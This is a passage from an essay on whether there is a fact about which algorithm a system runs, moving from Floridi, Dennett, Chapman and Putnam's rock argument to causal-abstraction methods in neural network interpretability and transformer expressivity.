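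Time raises a similar problem. The usual definition of an algorithm specifies the order of its steps but not how long they take. Suppose someone pauses a conscious program halfway through an experience and restarts it 1,000 years later. It is unclear whether the experience would last 1,000 years, stop and resume, or seem uninterrupted. One can avoid the question by defining the computation to include the correct timing, a requirement that a digital computer with a clock could meet.

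The analogue objection adds the possibility that consciousness requires analogue processing itself. An accurate digital simulation of the brain would then not be enough, although a machine with suitable analogue hardware might be. An analogue device represents something with a physical quantity that gets larger or smaller with it, as a thermometer represents temperature by the height of its mercury. A digital computer stores the temperature as a string of digits instead.

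People who think that hardware matters may deny that two systems are equivalent even if their algorithms match perfectly. Integrated information theory, for example, measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ, which depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. A system whose signals never return to an earlier part has a Φ of zero. Such a system can compute the parity of a fixed-length string by giving each bit its own circuit and passing the result along. A single circuit can do the same if its output returns to it before the next bit arrives. The outputs are the same, but under this theory the first system cannot be conscious, while a system with feedback can have a Φ above zero. Simulating the feedback in software on an ordinary chip would not help, because Φ depends on the chip's physical connections.

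The same objection can apply at more than one level of description. Critics often say that current theories pay too much attention to the firing of neurons and ignore other activity in the brain. This could mean that the brain's behaviour is too complex for a digital computer to reproduce in a reasonable time, that its processing is analogue, or that its chemistry is necessary. Or it could mean only that the right algorithm has to include more detail, in which case a programmer could meet the objection by writing a better simulation.

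## The view that the purpose of the description decides

Someone who uses a parity checker to find errors in messages needs to know that it outputs 1 when the number of ones is odd, but someone who repairs it needs to know which wire carries the stored bit. Some philosophers think that a level of description is good or bad only for some use. They can agree that speed matters to a person who needs a quick answer and that internal organisation matters to a person with a broken machine, but they deny that either one determines the right level of description for everybody.

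### Floridi's sets of observables

In *The Method of Levels of Abstraction*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi turned this idea into a definition. He starts with a typed variable, which is a name together with the set of values it can take. An observable is a typed variable together with a statement of which feature of a system it represents. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables.

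For example, a driver in Rome can describe a traffic light with one observable, colour, which has the values red, amber and green. An engineer who builds the light instead needs the wavelength, a positive number. Each colour corresponds to a band of wavelengths, so one can work out the driver's description from the engineer's but not the other way round. A driver in Oxford needs a fourth value, because the lights there show red and amber together for part of the cycle.

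Sometimes neither description can be worked out from the other. For example, a wine taster describes a bottle by its colour, sweetness and acidity, while a buyer wants to know its maker, vintage, supplier and price.

By this definition, translating the parity machine into predicate logic doesn't change the level of description. The rule table and the formulas have the same observables: the machine's state, the position of its head and the symbol in each square. A customer who looks only at the input and the output uses a different level, whatever the notation.

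A badly chosen level of description can make an orderly system look random. Floridi imagines watching a game of chess while seeing only which pieces are in each column of the board, not where in the column they are. A rook that moves along its column seems to stay still, and the viewer can't tell in advance whether a move will capture anything. With a similar view of the rows added, the viewer can reconstruct the ordinary game.

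Floridi wants researchers to state their level of abstraction before they build a theory, so that everyone knows which questions the theory could answer. He objects that Marr and others treated certain levels as the right ones because they assumed that systems were organised into those levels, as Newell did with the knowledge level.

### Dennett's chess computer

Floridi's definition allows any set of observables, including useless ones. In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) tried to explain why a few descriptions work so much better than the rest. His main example is a chess computer inside the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life.

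The Game of Life runs on a grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, each cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who knows the state of the whole grid can use this rule to predict the grid's future perfectly.

People who watch the grid soon start talking about patterns larger than single cells. Five cells in a certain arrangement form a "glider", which returns to its original shape every four ticks, one square further along a diagonal. Another arrangement, an "eater", can destroy a glider and then repair itself. The cells never move, so a description that mentions only cells contains no moving objects. Predicting what a glider will do is quick but a little risky, because stray cells may get in the way.

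Streams of gliders can serve as the tape of a universal Turing machine, and a universal machine can run a chess program. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing a universal Turing machine would need about 10¹³ cells. If each cell were a millimetre wide, the screen would be about three kilometres across. Dennett describes several ways to predict what such a machine will do next when it is playing chess against itself.

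| Level | What one keeps track of | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Which cells are on | Nothing |
| Turing machine | The symbols on the tape and the machine's state | Stray cells damage the machine |
| Chess player | The position, the possible moves and the reasons for each | Stray cells damage the machine, or the program plays badly |

Someone who treats the system as a chess player can often work out White's most likely move in their head. Dennett compares this with calculating a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. A computer that updates a billion cells per second would need more than 28 years to calculate three trillion cells through 300,000 ticks.

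Describing the machine as a chess player takes far less work than tracking its cells, but the two levels are also useful for different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a stray glider is about to wreck the machine has to look at the cells, because the chess position doesn't show it. The chess level is needed to explain why White gave up a rook, since a list of cells doesn't show the reason.

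### Why the patterns are real

Dennett thinks that the chess player is really there in the cells, and he supports this with a test based on compression. He counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For example, sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits. If the picture shows regular stripes with nine dots wrong, describing the stripes and listing the nine exceptions, at ten bits each, takes far fewer. If the dots are random, no description is shorter than the full list.

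The last clause matters when the picture is messier. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions at ten bits each takes 2,250 bits, more than sending the whole picture would take. A better code needs only about 730 bits, so the stripes are still a real pattern, even for someone who doesn't know the code. Parity easily passes the test, because one short sentence about odd numbers of ones can replace all 1,048,576 entries in a table of the parity of every 20-bit string.

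Data can contain more than one real pattern, and Dennett regards the choice among them as practical. He imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones assumes simple stripes and accepts many errors. Brown uses a more complicated pattern that predicts some of those errors. Brown wins a larger share of bets, but each bet takes longer to work out, so Jones may earn just as much by making more of them. Both patterns are real, since both predict the dots better than chance. Which one to use depends on how quickly one needs an answer and how much errors matter.

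Dennett draws a bolder conclusion about beliefs and desires. Two observers might attribute different beliefs to a woman called Ella and both predict her behaviour well, even if they sometimes disagree about, say, whether she will order steak or lobster. If neither observer could improve by studying their failed predictions, Dennett thinks no deeper fact would settle what Ella really believes.

A common objection is that this view makes having beliefs depend on the observer. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* illustrates the objection with a Martian scientist who can predict everything a person does from physics alone. We need to attribute beliefs to the person to make predictions, but the Martian doesn't, so the person seems to have beliefs relative to us but not to the Martian.

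In *The intentional stance*, Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict the exact movements of the broker's fingers on the phone and the vibrations of the vocal cords. But they miss a real pattern if they don't see that many other movements, even by a different person, would have had the same effect on the market. This is a good reply, because whether other movements would have had that effect doesn't depend on what the Martians need to know. It also implies that purpose determines which pattern to use, but not which patterns exist.

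### Chapman's answers to "But Church-Turing!"

David Chapman, who wrote his doctoral thesis on machine vision, applies a practical standard to human thought. In "A First Lesson in Meta-rationality", on the website Meaningness, he describes rationality as working within a system of rules, as in solving a sudoku. He uses "meta-rationality" to mean choosing, changing or inventing such systems.

Chapman's examples are Bongard problems, which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard designed in the 1960s as a test for AI. Each problem has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the task is to find the rule that separates them. In an easy one, the shapes on one side have straight edges and those on the other have smooth curves. In a harder one, the pictures on the left have four line segments and those on the right have five. One picture on the right is an H. Most people would count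 three lines in it, but here it counts as five, because the crossbar divides each upright in two. He concludes that what counts as one object depends on what a person is doing.

He expected some readers to object that the Church-Turing thesis makes talk of meta-rationality empty. This applies the "just" version of the equivalence argument to thinking. The objection is that people can't do anything a computer can't, so whatever they do to solve these puzzles is an algorithm. An algorithm is a system of rules, so on this view solving the puzzles is just ordinary rationality.

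Chapman offers "two and a half answers". One of them accepts the premise and shows that the conclusion doesn't follow:

1. Suppose that people are algorithms.
2. People often think irrationally.
3. So some algorithms think irrationally.
4. So being an algorithm cannot be what makes thought rational.

The argument is valid, but it shows only that the Church-Turing thesis can't prove that ordinary rational thought is enough to solve Bongard problems. It doesn't show that they require anything more.

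Another answer depends on what Chapman means by "system", which is roughly a set of rules that fits in a book weighing less than ten kilograms and that a person can consciously follow. If a person is an algorithm, it is probably far too long for the book and too strange to follow. Nobody can write it down at present, so even if we knew for certain that human thought was a system, we couldn't use it as one. His remaining half answer is that the thesis probably implies very little about how people think, except that they can't compute uncomputable functions.

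A commenter on LessWrong objected that Chapman often writes as if no system can do something when he means that no system that a person could follow can. Readers may mistakenly think he is denying that a computer could ever solve the puzzles. The commenter compared this to calling both chaotic and truly random processes "unpredictable", even though better measurements would improve forecasts only of the chaotic ones. Another commenter preferred Chapman's usage and thought people should add a label when they mean an ideal system that nobody could use in practice.

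The distinction matters because machines can follow rules that people can't. Ten kilograms of ordinary paper, printed on both sides, holds about 12 million characters. A small language model has several billion numbers, and printing nine billion would take roughly 30 tonnes. Nobody could work through them by hand, but a computer does it easily. Chapman's conclusion is therefore reasonable for someone who wants rules to teach or follow, but not for someone who wants to build a machine.

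### Bongard problems and deep learning

Chapman also suggested that a program that solves Bongard problems might have to be able to do anything a person can, since almost any fact could be relevant to a rule. He was "pretty sure" that deep learning, the method behind current AI models, would make no progress on them, but said he would be excited to be wrong.

He was wrong, although early models that process both pictures and text did struggle. Wüst et al. (2025), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, found that such models often failed on concepts as simple as spirals, even when asked directly whether a picture showed one. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the models it tested solved 53 of Bongard's original 100 problems between them.

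In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) added a way for models to test their guesses with programs. They compared the results with earlier figures for people and for OpenAI's o1 model.

| Solver | Problems solved, out of about 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 24 |
| GPT-4o with programs | 31 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 44 |
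| Average person | 47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with programs | 51 |
| Average of the five best people | 63 |

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current ones are far more capable.

In the version with programs, the model proposes 12 possible rules for each problem and writes Python programs to check them. For example, a program that separates long shapes from compact ones measures how round each shape is, and a search procedure finds the best cut-off. If no program sorts at least 90% of the examples correctly, the model judges the pictures in words instead.

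Whether a rule was better expressed as a program or in words depended on the rule, even within one small set of puzzles. When Langenfeld and colleagues gave Claude the correct rule and asked it to sort new pictures, it was right 79% of the time on spatial problems with programs alone and 74% with words. On problems about general concepts, it was right 90% of the time with words and 86% with programs.

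The models may have seen some of the answers in training, since people have discussed these puzzles online for years and Chapman's essay gives several solutions. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the left and right sides while supplying the rule, and Claude's accuracy hardly changed. Claude had therefore probably not just memorised which pictures belong on which side. The test can't show whether Claude had memorised the rules.

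New puzzles reduce this problem. In *RuleForge*, Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026) generated 108,797 of them and used 86,000 for training. This training raised the score of a model called UniLIP on multiple-choice questions from 64% to 85% for familiar rules, and from 38% to 66% for new combinations of rules. The model did less well when it had to write a program that draws scenes matching a new combination of rules. Only 38% of those scenes were correct. These puzzles are also narrower than Bongard's, because they are all built from 62 basic rules, whereas a person solving Bongard's puzzles doesn't know what kind of rule to expect.

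The results refute Chapman's forecast but not his argument about the ten-kilogram book. Training produced algorithms that solve many of the puzzles, and nobody had to write out the rules for solving them.

### When two programs are the same algorithm

The mathematician Richard Shore asked for an exact definition of "algorithm" that would settle when two programs express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such definition is possible, partly because whether two programs express the same algorithm depends on what someone wants to do with them.

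One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. Euclid repeatedly subtracted the smaller number from the larger until the two were equal. The usual modern version divides and keeps the remainder. Most people call both "the Euclidean algorithm". For 1,000,000 and 1, Euclid's version takes 999,999 subtractions, while the modern version takes one division. A programmer who cares about speed has good reason to call them different algorithms. A mathematician who wants to extend the method from numbers to polynomials cares mainly that each division leaves something smaller, and may treat both as the same.

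Rewriting the two versions as Turing machines would not settle the question. If the tape represents each number as a row of marks, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so both versions could become the same program, and the difference that people disagree about would be lost.

In another example, one program decodes a message and a second program checks the decoded text. The computer can store the whole decoded message and then check it, which is fast but takes a lot of memory if the message is long. Or it can store almost nothing and decode the message again from the start whenever the checker needs another character. This takes little memory, but the time can grow with the square of the message's length. The difference may be a minor detail on a large computer with time to spare, but a very small device may not have enough memory to use the first method.

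Blass and colleagues also doubt that "the same algorithm" can be an equivalence relation, which would require that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Consider a program that finds the parity of 20 bits by looking up the first k bits in a table and then flipping the answer for every later 1. When k is 1, it works much like the parity machine. When k is 20, it only looks up the answer in a table of 1,048,576 entries. Increasing k by one seems like a small change to the same algorithm, but after 19 such changes the algorithm looks completely different. Blass and colleagues describe a similar series of programs that follow a tree of yes-or-no questions.

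In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, Yanofsky tried to define algorithms as groups of similar programs, but he admitted that whether two programs are essentially the same is "really a subjective decision". The strictest definition would count every program as a separate algorithm, and the loosest would count all weakly equivalent programs as the same one, including the parity machine and the theorem generator. Few people would want to use the word in either way, but the equivalence theorems don't show which definition between these extremes to choose.

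### Whether any description will do

If a description is good or bad only for some purpose, every description may seem as good as any other. An astrologer could say that horoscopes suit their purposes, and that nobody else's purposes count for more.

Floridi rejects the idea that "anything goes" as long as one states the level of abstraction. He points out that we can compare levels by how well they fit together, how fully they use the available data, and how well they meet the demands for explanation and prediction. Dennett observes that people have got rich by selling the patterns in astrology but not by betting on them. He also notes that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas.

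These replies work because a purpose sets a standard that a description can fail to meet. If the aim is to detect a single flipped bit anywhere in a message, adding a parity bit works, but adding a second copy of the first bit doesn't, because it misses errors in the other bits. Somebody chose the aim, but whether each method achieves it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The standard is less clear when the purpose is to understand a system, since people disagree about what understanding requires. The view also gives no way to rank purposes. A factory owner may describe a machine as one that fills 500 bottles an hour, while a worker describes it as one that traps fingers. Both descriptions can be accurate, and each is useful to the person who gives it. If the two disagree about which description to put on a sign beside the machine, they have to agree on the sign's purpose before they can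 choose.

Supporters of internal organisation can reply that many purposes favour the same description. Someone who wants to repair a parity checker, predict the effect of a fault or add a new feature needs to know where it stores its bit. Engineers therefore have a good reason to keep a circuit diagram, but a customer who only wants to know whether a message arrived intact doesn't need one.

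## Is there a fact about which algorithm a system runs?

People designed the parity checker, so engineers have a circuit diagram for it. Nobody designed the brain, and although programmers choose a neural network's layout, training sets the numbers that determine what it does. To say which algorithm such a system runs, someone has to match its states to the algorithm's steps. People who judge descriptions by internal organisation need some of these matches to be right and others wrong, while those who judge by purpose can accept several equally good ones. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that such matches are far too easy to find.

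### A rock that computes parity

In an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality*, Putnam claimed that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape to write on. The parity machine is nearly one, since it never uses what it has written. On the input 1011, it goes through the states Even, Odd, Odd, Even, Odd and Halt. Putnam's argument, applied to this run, goes as follows:

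1. Watch a rock for six minutes. Heat, light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice.
2. Let r₁ be the set of physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to r₆. These sets do not overlap.
3. Define "Even" as r₁ or r₄, "Odd" as r₂, r₃ or r₅, and "Halt" as r₆.
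4. By these definitions, the rock goes through Even, Odd, Odd, Even, Odd and Halt.
5. Given the laws of physics and the rock's surroundings, each state leads to the next. The rock therefore has the right states in the right order, each causing the next, so it implements the run.

With other definitions, the same six minutes would be a run of some other automaton. A rock has no outputs to compare with those of a real parity checker, but Putnam argued that a system implements every automaton whose inputs and outputs match its own. If he was right, any two weakly equivalent systems are also strongly equivalent.

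In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, John Searle (1990) similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of movements among its molecules has the same structure as the program. He concluded that people assign computation to physical objects rather than discover it in them. He accepted that a stricter definition of computation might exclude the wall, but thought that physical states would still count as symbols only because someone treated them that way.

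Putnam made a milder point in *The Project of Artificial Intelligence*, one of his Gifford Lectures. An automaton can simulate any physical system that exists for a limited time, to any chosen accuracy. But the simulation need not be "perspicuous", meaning that it may not make the system's behaviour easy to grasp. For an aeroplane flying below the speed of sound, treating the air as a continuous fluid is more revealing than treating it as an automaton.

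### Chalmers's two requirements

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), the philosopher David Chalmers objected that Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock happened to do. If the input had been 1010 instead of 1011, a parity checker would have output 0, but Putnam's definitions do not settle what the rock would have done. Chalmers argued that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have followed the automaton's rules in situations that did not occur.

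Chalmers found that this requirement is too weak by itself. A rock could meet it for automata without inputs if it contained a part that ticks like a clock and a part that stays where we set it, like a dial. Or suppose a device stores every bit it receives and then looks up the parity of the whole string in a table. It follows the rules of the one-bit parity program on every input if we label its memory states "even" or "odd", and it also follows the rules of a counter if we label them by the number of ones.

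He therefore also required the states to have parts. In a binary counter, the state is a row of digits, and each digit's next value depends on the present digits and the new bit. A device that implements the counter needs a separate physical part for each digit, and the parts have to affect one another correctly for every combination of digits. With 20 digits, there are 1,048,576 combinations. The device that stores the whole string is not a binary counter, because it has no part that holds the third digit of the count.

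This is a good answer to the rock and the wall, because anyone can label a sequence of states after it has happened without learning anything about the rock. But a device can meet both requirements for more than one automaton. Suppose an electronic component has three voltages: low, medium and high. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. With low as 0 and high as 1, the component computes "and" if we count medium as 0, and "or" if we count medium as 1. Both descriptions are correct for every possible input. The philosopher Oron Shagrir calls this simultaneous implementation. He uses such cases to argue against the claim that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, because one system might then have several different minds.

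Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argued against the first requirement. He defended a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the sequence of states in one run of an automaton. He also questioned why rules that a run never uses should matter. On the input 1011, for example, the parity machine never uses its rules for reading a 0 or a blank in state Even. Deleting those two rules beforehand would not change the run.

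This is a serious objection if the question is whether running a program produces an experience, since it would be odd for the experience to depend on rules that affected nothing. It is less serious for someone who wants to predict or repair the machine, because without the two rules the machine would get stuck on the first bit of 0110.

Chalmers's requirements also do not determine how much detail a description should include. Jablonski's *Relativity of Computational Descriptions* uses Marr's example of a housefly that lands when the image in front of it expands quickly enough. A robot fly could store the image as a grid of pixels and compare each new image with enlarged copies of the last one. It could enlarge an image by multiplying each pixel's distance from the centre, and do the multiplication as a series of operations on bits. The real fly does something else with nerve cells, so the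 two flies match only at the top level of description and perhaps for a level or two below it.

Jablonski concludes that whether two systems run the same algorithm depends on the level of description the observer chooses, much as Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich concluded about the two versions of Euclid's method. At any given level, though, there is still a fact to find out, such as whether the real fly compares successive images. Chalmers's test can therefore show that one description is false even when several others are true.

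A designer's intentions can narrow the choice further. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, prove that one can interpret a universal computer as running any program by considering only the starting states in which that program is loaded. This is less alarming than Putnam's result, because it means only that a computer can run different programs. But Wolpert and Korbel also discuss brains, single cells and insect colonies, for which no designer has fixed what the states stand for. They treat choosing "the" computation from the many possible ones as an open problem. A neural network falls between these cases, because its designers decide what its inputs and outputs mean but not what happens inside it.

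### Copying "odd so far" from one run to another

Researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a brain. A network consists of layers of units, and each unit computes a number, called its activation, from the previous layer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out which algorithms trained networks run. One of the field's main ideas, causal abstraction, is close to Chalmers's account. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if one can map the network's states to the algorithm's states so that changing a state in one has the same effect as changing the matching state in the other. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave a general definition in 2019, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed it into a test for neural networks.

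The test uses interchange interventions, which copy part of one run into another. Suppose that a network outputs the parity of four bits, and we suspect that certain units store whether the first two bits contain an odd number of ones. We can check this as follows:

1. Run the network on 1100 and record the activations of these units. Since the first two bits are 11, they should stand for "even so far".
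2. Run the network on 1011. The first two bits are 10, so the same units should now stand for "odd so far".
3. Before the run continues, replace these activations with the recorded ones.
4. If we are right, the network will combine "even so far" with the last two bits, 11, and output 0 instead of 1.

In general, if we copy the activations from a run on the string s into a run on the string b, the output should be

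(s₁ + s₂ + b₃ + b₄) mod 2

There are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of four-bit strings. The network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions for which it gives the predicted output.

A binary counter would also pass this test, because only its last digit affects the answer. The one-bit program is therefore a causal abstraction of the counter. The counter is not a causal abstraction of the one-bit program, because the one-bit program has no parts that hold the other digits.

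A real network may spread a piece of information over many units. For example, two units with activations x and y might store "odd so far" in the sum x + y, so that neither activation alone is enough to determine it. Geiger and colleagues' method therefore converts a layer's activations to new coordinates before the swap and converts them back afterwards. Here, rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives one coordinate proportional to x + y. The conversion function is called an alignment map, and a computer searches for the map that gives the highest accuracy. In the original method, the map had to be linear, which here means a rotation or a reflection.

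### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, under five assumptions, that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. The paper considers only interventions that use values the network or algorithm could produce from some input.

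| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of texts and digital images |
| Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer | Proved for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding |
| In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output | Can fail in theory but seems to hold in practice |
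| The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables, with one to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network performs the task correctly | True of well-trained networks on simple tasks |

The four-bit parity network shows how the proof works. Because different inputs produce different activations, a map can make every new coordinate identify the whole input. Suppose we run the network on 1011 and replace one coordinate with its value from 1100. The remaining coordinates still identify 1011, so the layer now contains a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run. The map has to convert this combination back into activations, but we can choose which ones. By the third assumption, some activations lead to the output 0, which the algorithm predicts, so we choose those. If we do the same for all 240 pairs of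 different strings, the network passes the test perfectly, but only because the map contains a list of the right answers.

A map can thus meet the requirement about other inputs without revealing anything about the network. It avoids Chalmers's second requirement because its coordinates need not be separate physical parts. The strictest form of causal abstraction assigns each variable its own units, but it would miss information that a network spreads over many units.

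The theorem shows that such maps exist, but not that a computer could find them. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks to serve as the maps. Their first task used two pairs of short lists of numbers. The answer is "true" if the lists match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the lists in each pair match and then compares the two results.

With linear maps, the accuracy for this algorithm fell substantially in the third layer of a trained network, which seemed to show where the network stored the two results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even in untrained networks with random weights.

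The maps did not succeed with every algorithm. For one that copied the first list and did all the computation in the last step, accuracy stayed around 50%, about what guessing would give. A map for this algorithm could learn 1,000 training examples almost perfectly, but with 1,280,000 it reached no more than about 55% even on those examples, probably because it was too small to store such a complicated function.

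Their second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly weighted models of every size. The two smallest models did not learn the task even after full training.

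The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map had almost perfect accuracy from the start of training. A linear map approached perfect accuracy only late in training, roughly as the model improved. The theorem covers only networks that perform the task, so the results for random networks go beyond it.

Sutter and colleagues also tested networks whose algorithm they knew. Let a, b and c each be true or false. The formulas "(a and b) or (b and c)" and "b and (a or c)" always have the same value, but their intermediate results differ. The researchers trained one network to store the first formula's intermediate results in particular units, and another to store the second's. They then checked each network for both algorithms in the layer where the results were stored.

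| Network trained to use | Kind of map | Accuracy for the right algorithm | Accuracy for the wrong algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a and b) or (b and c) | linear | about 100% | about 75% |
| (a and b) or (b and c) | non-linear | about 100% | almost as high |
| b and (a or c) | linear | about 100% | about 65% |
| b and (a or c) | non-linear | 100% | 100% |

This is the clearest evidence that unrestricted maps cannot identify an algorithm, because we know which algorithm is right here and the wrong one also passes the test. It is weaker evidence that linear maps can, because the training put the intermediate results in units where a linear map could easily find them, and ordinary training might not.

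A test limited to linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, but a test that allows any map accepts almost anything.

### 45,000 explanations of a two-bit network

Banning complicated maps does not guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three units each, small enough to check every part by computer.

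They first looked for circuits, which are parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret a circuit's units as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. That makes about 45,500 explanations of how the network computes XOR.

They also tried starting from an algorithm. For example, one can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". They chose two candidate algorithms and searched for units that matched the intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

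As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one explanation based on a circuit.

These numbers partly reflect the task. Two bits allow only four different inputs, apart from some random noise, so few tests can expose a wrong explanation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations per gate, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two conflicting explanations, although a network could store the same value twice. But the problem also appears beyond XOR. They trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s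 and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Which restrictions help

One reason to prefer linear maps is that a layer typically begins by calculating weighted sums of the activations it receives, so later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly. A complicated map might extract something that the rest of the network never uses. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, including work on how recurrent networks remember sequences. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even a linear map may add something that the network had not learned. They lean towards thinking that their language models stored the information linearly, but admit that they cannot justify this formally.

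Simplicity is a more general restriction, and it clearly excludes the rock. We can read a parity machine's state with a short rule, such as "high voltage means odd", which works for strings of any length. Putnam's definitions need a new entry for every minute. The invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity implies that they would be longer than the parity machine's rule in any language if the run is long enough.

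Simplicity is less helpful when two maps are both fairly short, because the choice of language may then decide which is shorter. There is also no agreed way to weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy. Researchers argued about the same trade-off for probes, small programs that they train to extract information from a network's activations, and never settled it. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more unit. Still, the complexity a map needs can be informative even if we set no strict limit on it. For example, as the largest Pythia model learned its task, simpler and simpler maps became good enough.

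Chalmers's first requirement implies that a map should be tested on new inputs, since a real implementation should work in cases nobody has checked. Sutter and colleagues trained maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with others. They could not find a map that worked for the random language model. For the trained model, a non-linear map was still perfect and a linear one did fairly well. The earlier maps for the random model had apparently depended on particular names.

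But this restriction is not enough, because the accuracies for the matching lists and the two formulas also came from inputs that the maps had not seen in training. A map can do well on new inputs if it has learned to do part of the task itself, and a random network may help by passing on nearly all the information in the input.

One remedy is to train the same kind of map on a random network and count only how much better the map does on the trained network. In 2024, Aryaman Arora and colleagues used a related control that measures how much a method can memorise. Such a comparison can show that training changed the network without showing which algorithm the network learned.

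Other researchers have suggested that an explanation should do more than score well on one test. Méloux and colleagues propose that it should account for every part of the network, including the parts it leaves out, and pass several kinds of test. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in 2025 that questions about which computation a system implements are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. Wolpert and Korbel instead aim to identify all the computations a system can be said to perform, without choosing one.

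### What would settle the question

In the most direct test, one team could train many networks to run known algorithms and to store the intermediate results in different ways, some of them non-linear. A second team would choose its restriction on maps in advance and then try to identify the algorithms without being told what they were. If one restriction worked for nearly all the networks, that would be strong evidence that people can discover which algorithm a network runs. But if each way of storing the results needed a different restriction, the second team would have to know much of the answer before it started.

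If nobody trained a network to run a particular algorithm, researchers have no known answer to check their explanations against. They can still compare what rival explanations predict about damage, unusual inputs and further training. For example, suppose that a, b and c are all true. In "(a and b) or (b and c)", a fault that makes one of the two intermediate results false does not change the answer, because the other is still true. In "b and (a or c)", a fault that makes either "b" or "(a or c)" false makes the answer false. Researchers could therefore tell the two algorithms apart by damaging the network, as with the one-bit program and the binary counter.

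If explanations keep disagreeing like this, experiments can rule some of them out, and people who think internal organisation determines which algorithm a system runs are right that there is something to discover. The rock and the known-algorithm networks already show that some descriptions are wrong. But two explanations might make the same predictions about every fault, every input and every later change, just as Anderson's theories of mental imagery were designed to make the same predictions about behaviour. Méloux and colleagues compare such cases to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same results. Physicists use whichever makes a problem easier to solve.

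## Does power in principle predict what can be built or learned?

The parity machine works because somebody wrote its six rules. A neural network instead gets its weights from training, which adjusts these numbers in many small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. A proof that some set of weights would compute a function therefore doesn't show that training will find them. Researchers have studied both whether such weights exist and whether training finds them for the transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, and the answers often differ.

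### One pass through a transformer

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens and processes it in a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions. The network gives each earlier position a score, the softmax function turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and the current position receives an average of the information at those positions, weighted by their shares. After the last layer, the network outputs one token.

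In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in one such pass. If the number of digits in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length, every function it can compute in one pass belongs to the class TC⁰. This class contains the functions that circuits can compute with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The circuits can use "and", "or" and "not" gates, as well as threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a certain number of their inputs are 1.

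Parity belongs to TC⁰. For four bits, let T₁ be 1 if at least one bit is 1, T₂ be 1 if at least two are, and so on. The parity is then

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄

For 1011, which has three ones, this gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. A string of n bits needs n threshold gates side by side and one more gate to combine them, so two layers are enough for any length.

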